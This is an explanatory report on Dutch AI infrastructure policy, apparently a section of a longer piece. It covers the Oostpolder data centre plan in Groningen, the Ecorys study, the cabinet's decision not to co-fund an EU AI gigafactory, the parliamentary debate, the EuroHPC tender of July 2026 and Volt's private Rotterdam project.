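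The appeal has a real chance of succeeding. Three months before the vote, Commissie mer, the independent commission that reviews environmental impact reports, advised the province in *Inpassingsplan bedrijventerrein Oostpolder* (2025) to fill several gaps first. It was not convinced that the plan would leave protected nature unharmed, partly because of nitrogen and partly because the province had left the effects of cooling water to later permits. Dutch law allows such a plan only if there is no reasonable scientific doubt on this point. The commission also wanted to know how much the emergency diesel generators common at data centres would pollute the air. It noted competing claims on Eemshaven itself from the armed forces and for new nuclear power stations.

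Even if the plan survives, a data centre may have to wait. Particle.news' *Groningen Approves 600-Hectare Oostpolder Industrial Park as Datacenters Remain Possible* reports that the province will admit data centres only after it has leased 200 hectares. The rule remains unconfirmed, as this short news summary is its only known source. Provincie Groningen's April 2026 letter discusses the conditions for data centres in the Oostpolder but does not mention the rule.

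If the report is right, other companies would first have to take half of the available land. The plan reserves 120 hectares for hydrogen production, so one large hydrogen project and one or two factories could be enough. But these industries are switching to electricity slowly, and they would need grid capacity too. Particle.news reports that the ChristenUnie, a Christian party, proposed a threshold of 350 hectares, which would have left 50 hectares for data centres, about enough for one gigafactory. Pascal Roemers, a member of the provincial executive, rejected the proposal as legally untenable.

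### Objections and the province's reply

Data centres have divided the province for years. In 2022 the executive was open to one or two very large ones in the Oostpolder, though no company had yet asked to build one. The four parties that later formed the provincial coalition agreed to provide no more land for them, arguing that the extra jobs did not justify the pressure on power, water and space. A clear majority of the council was opposed, but the executive still left room for data centres of up to 50 hectares and pointed to interest from companies, as Computable reported.

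GroenLinks, the green party, eventually dropped its demand for a ban and asked for conditions instead. The council then passed a motion calling for rules that would require data centres in the Oostpolder to be in public hands to a considerable extent, contribute to Dutch and European digital autonomy, and fall entirely under European privacy and security law. The province of Groningen replied in April 2026 that it was working on an assessment framework, which would become binding once the council adopted it. A European gigafactory could meet the last two conditions fairly easily. Public ownership is more doubtful, because most of the investment would be private and the public funding would not necessarily buy a share in the company.

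Omroep Het Hogeland's *Gemeentebestuur stelt reactienota ontwikkeling Oostpolder vast* (2022) reports 26 responses to the first formal documents, mostly about the choice of location, nuisance, quality of life and data centres. After the 2025 vote, residents of the nearby village of Oudeschip were bitterly disappointed about the loss of farmland. The province promised an advice desk for people whose property loses value and an insulation programme for the homes most exposed to noise. It refused to pay for residents' independent experts or legal proceedings, and would not extend the insulation programme to a hamlet almost five kilometres away.

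Even if the ruling in 2027 is favourable, each company that comes to the Oostpolder will need its own permit, and residents can object to that as well.

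## Why the government declined to fund a gigafactory, and what followed

In March 2026 the Dutch cabinet decided not to put public money into an AI gigafactory. The cabinet had no room in its budget and thought private investors could pay for one. The EU considered only bids from countries that had promised money in advance, so the decision kept Dutch sites out of the European tender that opened in July.

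### What Ecorys thought a gigafactory was worth

The ministry had asked Ecorys what a gigafactory in the Netherlands would add, compared with using one elsewhere in the EU. Van Benthem and colleagues concluded that only developers of large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, need 100,000 GPUs at once. They found no company in the Netherlands that could develop such a model. Other fields need far less computing power. The Danish supercomputer Gefion, their example from the drug industry, has 1,528 GPUs. They expected no economic benefit from the use of a Dutch gigafactory for about five years, unless a foreign developer used it.

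They estimated that it would still create about 4,000 full-time jobs during construction and 300 permanent ones, based on figures for a similar data centre in Narvik, Norway. The Norwegian figures they cite add up to 395 permanent jobs, 250 on site and 145 at suppliers. They put the Dutch government's share at about €700 million, or 17.5% of an average €4 billion project, which comes to €2.8 million per job on site. This share is half of the maximum public contribution, and the EU would pay the other half. The AI Factory in Groningen will cost about €2.2 million of Dutch public money per direct job, so jobs are a weak argument for either project.

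Van Benthem and colleagues thought €700 million would do less good if spent on a gigafactory than on other AI measures, such as support for AI companies and for organisations that want to use AI. They assumed this from the likely knock-on effects rather than calculating it. They followed the reasoning of a cost-benefit analysis but did not carry out a full one, and could not quantify the economic growth a gigafactory might bring.

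They also consulted only eight organisations, which did not include Eneco or Volt. Two of the eight, SURF and the cloud company Nebul, offer computing power on a smaller scale themselves. The finding about demand is probably still sound, because a Dutch company capable of training a frontier model would be hard to overlook.

They concluded that a gigafactory would be worth having if Dutch organisations had models to train that were too large for an ordinary AI Factory, and if the funding, power, land and customers were in place. They also gave a strong reason to want one in the Netherlands. They thought a single customer would occupy a whole gigafactory for months at a time, so the country would have little chance of using one abroad unless the government negotiated guaranteed access.

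### How long the largest training runs would take

Part of this reasoning depends on the Ecorys estimate that 100,000 GPUs can do about 10²⁵ calculations a month, when about 10²⁶ is more realistic. H100 chips would produce the lower figure only if they ran at 4% of their published speed instead of the usual 40% or so.

Van Benthem and colleagues argue that a training run of 10²⁷ calculations, ten times the size of those for the frontier models they describe, would take several years, by which time the chips would have lost their economic value. The run would take 100 months at the speed they use, but only ten at the corrected speed, or 20 even at half the usual efficiency. A gigafactory could therefore train at least one more generation of models than they allowed for.

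The correction also means a gigafactory would be easier to share. If a run of 10²⁶ calculations takes one month instead of ten, several customers could take turns within a year. This weakens the argument that the Netherlands would struggle to get time on a foreign site, although it doesn't address the lack of a Dutch company with a model to train.

### The joint procurement agreement

On 9 December 2025 ministers from the EU member states agreed on how to finance the gigafactories. EuroHPC and the participating countries would jointly buy computing time from the winning consortia. Before the tender opened, each country that wanted a site had to sign a joint procurement agreement and promise to pay its share of any gigafactory on its territory. The Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Voortgang AI-fabriek en AI-gigafabrieken initiatief* (2025) stresses that this would not commit a country to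 a particular consortium.

EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories* explains, with reference to the amended regulation, that the agreement had to come first because it contains the core elements of the tender. EuroHPC needed to know who would pay for computing time before offering to buy it. A bid from a country that had not signed would have lacked the national half of the public money. The cabinet told parliament in the Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025) that EuroHPC would not assess such bids, so no Dutch consortium, however good its plan, could compete unless the Netherlands signed.

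The ministers also agreed that one gigafactory could consist of several sites connected by fast networks, even in different countries. This brought the programme closer to the smaller, scattered clusters that Ecorys considered good enough for inference.

### From "no money reserved" to no

In the December letter, Karremans wrote that he expected the cabinet would have to decide by January. The cabinet had reserved no money, but civil servants were still studying both a Dutch gigafactory and cooperation with consortia abroad. Karremans urged the next cabinet to give the matter attention.

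A new cabinet had taken office before the decision was made. According to the Ministerie van Economische Zaken's decision note of 23 March 2026, officials established at a ministry meeting on 10 March that the budget had no room for the commitment. Willemijn Aerdts, the state secretary for the digital economy, informed parliament of the decision on 31 March in the *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, 2026).

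Aerdts wrote that the cabinet favoured gigafactories financed entirely by the market. The government would improve conditions for them, for instance by streamlining permits for data centres. It would continue to fund the AI Factory in Groningen and buy computing time as needed instead of reserving a large amount years ahead. Dutch companies, universities and public bodies could later buy time at market prices from gigafactories elsewhere in the EU.

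Waiting had advantages, since the ministries were still trying to work out their own demand and buying later would let the government choose newer chips. But Aerdts cited the Ecorys study's doubts about Dutch demand and left out its warning about access abroad, which bore directly on the plan to buy computing time there.

### Objections in parliament and the cabinet's reply

A parliamentary committee debated the decision a week later. In the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2026), El Boujdaini of the governing party D66 put the cost at about half a billion euros and found it understandable that the money wasn't available. Van den Berg of the right-wing party JA21 expected it to cost at least a billion and asked why the coalition praised digital independence without paying for it. Zwinkels of the Christian Democrats suggested working with Germany instead. El Boujdaini also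 called the Groningen project a gigafactory, repeating the confusion of 2025.

Eneco and Volt had the most to lose, since the decision ended the route for which they had submitted their plan. Vermeer, a member of parliament for the farmers' party BBB, raised the objections closest to their interests. In *Vragen van het lid Vermeer*, Vermeer (2026) asked whether the cabinet had first found that it had no money and only then looked for other reasons, and accused it of picking convenient passages from Wennink's report. That report calls for large private and public investments and warns that the market cannot yet finance some new initiatives alone.

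Aerdts (2026) rejected both accusations in *Kamervragen over de positie van het kabinet inzake AI-gigafabrieken*. Aerdts replied that the warning about private finance applies mainly to unproven markets, that Wennink makes an exception for the AI gigafactory because it is so commercial, and that European cloud companies were already raising their own capital for AI infrastructure. On the order of events, Aerdts said the ministry had considered the substance and the budget at the same time.

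Aerdts has the better argument about Wennink's report, because its passage on gigafactories is more specific than its general call for public money. Vermeer has a point about the order of events, because the cabinet had both the Ecorys study and Wennink's report in December and still left the decision open. The main new fact in the March note was the lack of money. Vermeer had asked for the papers behind the meeting of 10 March, and Aerdts answered by listing the main sources, most of which were already public.

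Vermeer also asked what would happen if computing power became scarce, citing The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, which expects countries to put their own interests first. Eneco has a stake in this argument because it paid the think tank for its study of a gigafactory's strategic value. Aerdts relied on the European rules on shared access but conceded that private providers might prioritize customers with contracts. The Netherlands will not be one of those customers, unlike the countries that signed the procurement agreement.

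Aerdts refused a request to reconsider, on the grounds that taking part would require a substantial commitment and would not guarantee a gigafactory, because a Dutch bid would still have to compete with others. The lack of a guarantee is a weaker objection than it sounds, because the commitment was to co-finance a gigafactory on Dutch territory. If every Dutch bid had failed, the government would presumably have had nothing to pay for.

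When the subject came up again on 17 June, Kathmann, a left-wing opposition member, complained in the Tweede Kamer's *Digitale infrastructuur en economie* that the cabinet had looked for money only in the state secretary's budget, knowing that it had put none there. In *Motie van het lid Kathmann*, Kathmann (2026) asked for scenarios by the first quarter of 2027 showing how much computing power and space the country needs and the investment required. A motion by El Boujdaini, Oualhadj and Verkuijlen (2026) asked the government to estimate its own needs for the next ten years and consider becoming a first customer for AI infrastructure, including a Dutch gigafactory. Aerdts had no objection to either motion. The second is close to what the cabinet had just declined, because the EU also supports its gigafactories by buying a large amount of computing time in advance.

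### The tender of July 2026

EuroHPC opened the tender on 30 July 2026. The EU now wanted up to seven gigafactories instead of five. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes the joint public purchase as an "anchor customer" that makes the investment less risky for private parties. EuroHPC expected to choose the winners in early 2027 and expected the sites to start work within 18 months.

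The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* lists eighteen member states that had signed the agreement by then, including France, Germany, Spain, Italy, Poland and Denmark. The Netherlands is not on the list. Neither is Austria, although its chancellor had publicly backed Vienna's bid in 2025.

The tender has two lots. The minimum chip numbers below come from Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), and the deadlines come from EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* reports that countries have to match the EU's contribution.

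| | Lot 1 | Lot 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gigafactories | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Minimum number of advanced chips | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Maximum EU support per project | €500 million | €1 billion |
| National share at that maximum | €500 million | €1 billion |
| Current deadline | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

If all seven projects received the maximum, the EU would pay €5 billion and the member states another €5 billion. DW (2026) also puts public funding at €10 billion and expects a further €20 billion from private investors.

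A Dutch gigafactory would therefore have cost the government up to €500 million or €1 billion, depending on its size. Members of parliament had mentioned the same two amounts, one for each lot, in April, and the Ecorys estimate of €700 million lies between them. The smaller amount is about seven times what the ministries are paying for the AI Factory in Groningen.

The government would not have had to pay all of this at once. The EU's support for a project in Lot 1 is at most €100 million in the first phase, and most of the money is to come from the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. Open Future puts the firm EU commitment at only about €1 billion so far. If the Netherlands had initially needed to match only the first phase, about €100 million would have been enough for a smaller gigafactory. That sum would have been much easier to find, but it is unclear whether EuroHPC would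 have accepted such a limited promise. Aerdts did not mention an amount in the March letter.

On 22 October Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the deadline had been moved from 12 November to 3 December after no bids had come in. The lack of bids three weeks before the original deadline proves little, since bidders for contracts of this size often wait until the last days. The next extension showed that even some countries that wanted a gigafactory were still looking for the money. On 5 November EuroHPC gave Lot 1 another two months so that member states could finish their budget procedures and submit their financial commitments.

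The extra time could also help a country that changes its mind, if EuroHPC still accepts new signatories. The Netherlands is unlikely to join late, because Aerdts ruled out a new decision in May and the scenarios that Kathmann requested may not arrive before Lot 1 closes. Dutch companies might still take part through a consortium whose site is in another country, since the tender allows cross-border projects. Lot 2 closed only on 3 December, and EuroHPC's page on the tender does not list any bidders.

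### Rotterdam without public money

Companies could still build a gigafactory in the Netherlands at their own expense, and Volt has continued with its plan for the Rotterdam port area, which came out of its 2025 joint submission with Eneco. Without EuroHPC as a buyer, Volt has to find customers for all of the capacity. It estimates that the first phase alone would cost €7.5 billion.

The Rotterdam project is outside the EU programme, so it is a gigafactory only in size. Aerdts (2026), in *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Aerdts*, noted in August that "data centre", "hyperscale data centre" and "AI gigafactory" overlap but are not interchangeable. The difference could affect the project's permits. The site may draw 750 megawatts, far above the power threshold for a hyperscale data centre, and Rotterdam is not one of the two municipalities selected for such centres, so the project may need an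 exemption. Aerdts wrote in March that current policy left room for existing private plans that complied with the law.

In October 2026 the project gained its first customer, Nebius, an Amsterdam company that rents out computing power for AI. The investors Ecorys interviewed had wanted this kind of agreement with buyers, along with stable income, before putting money into a gigafactory. Nebius is the kind of European cloud company that Aerdts had in mind in May, so the deal supports the cabinet's view that the market can provide at least some of the demand. It doesn't show whether Volt can raise the full €7.5 billion. If the site opens, the Dutch government will have no reserved share of its computing power and will have to rent what it needs at the market price.
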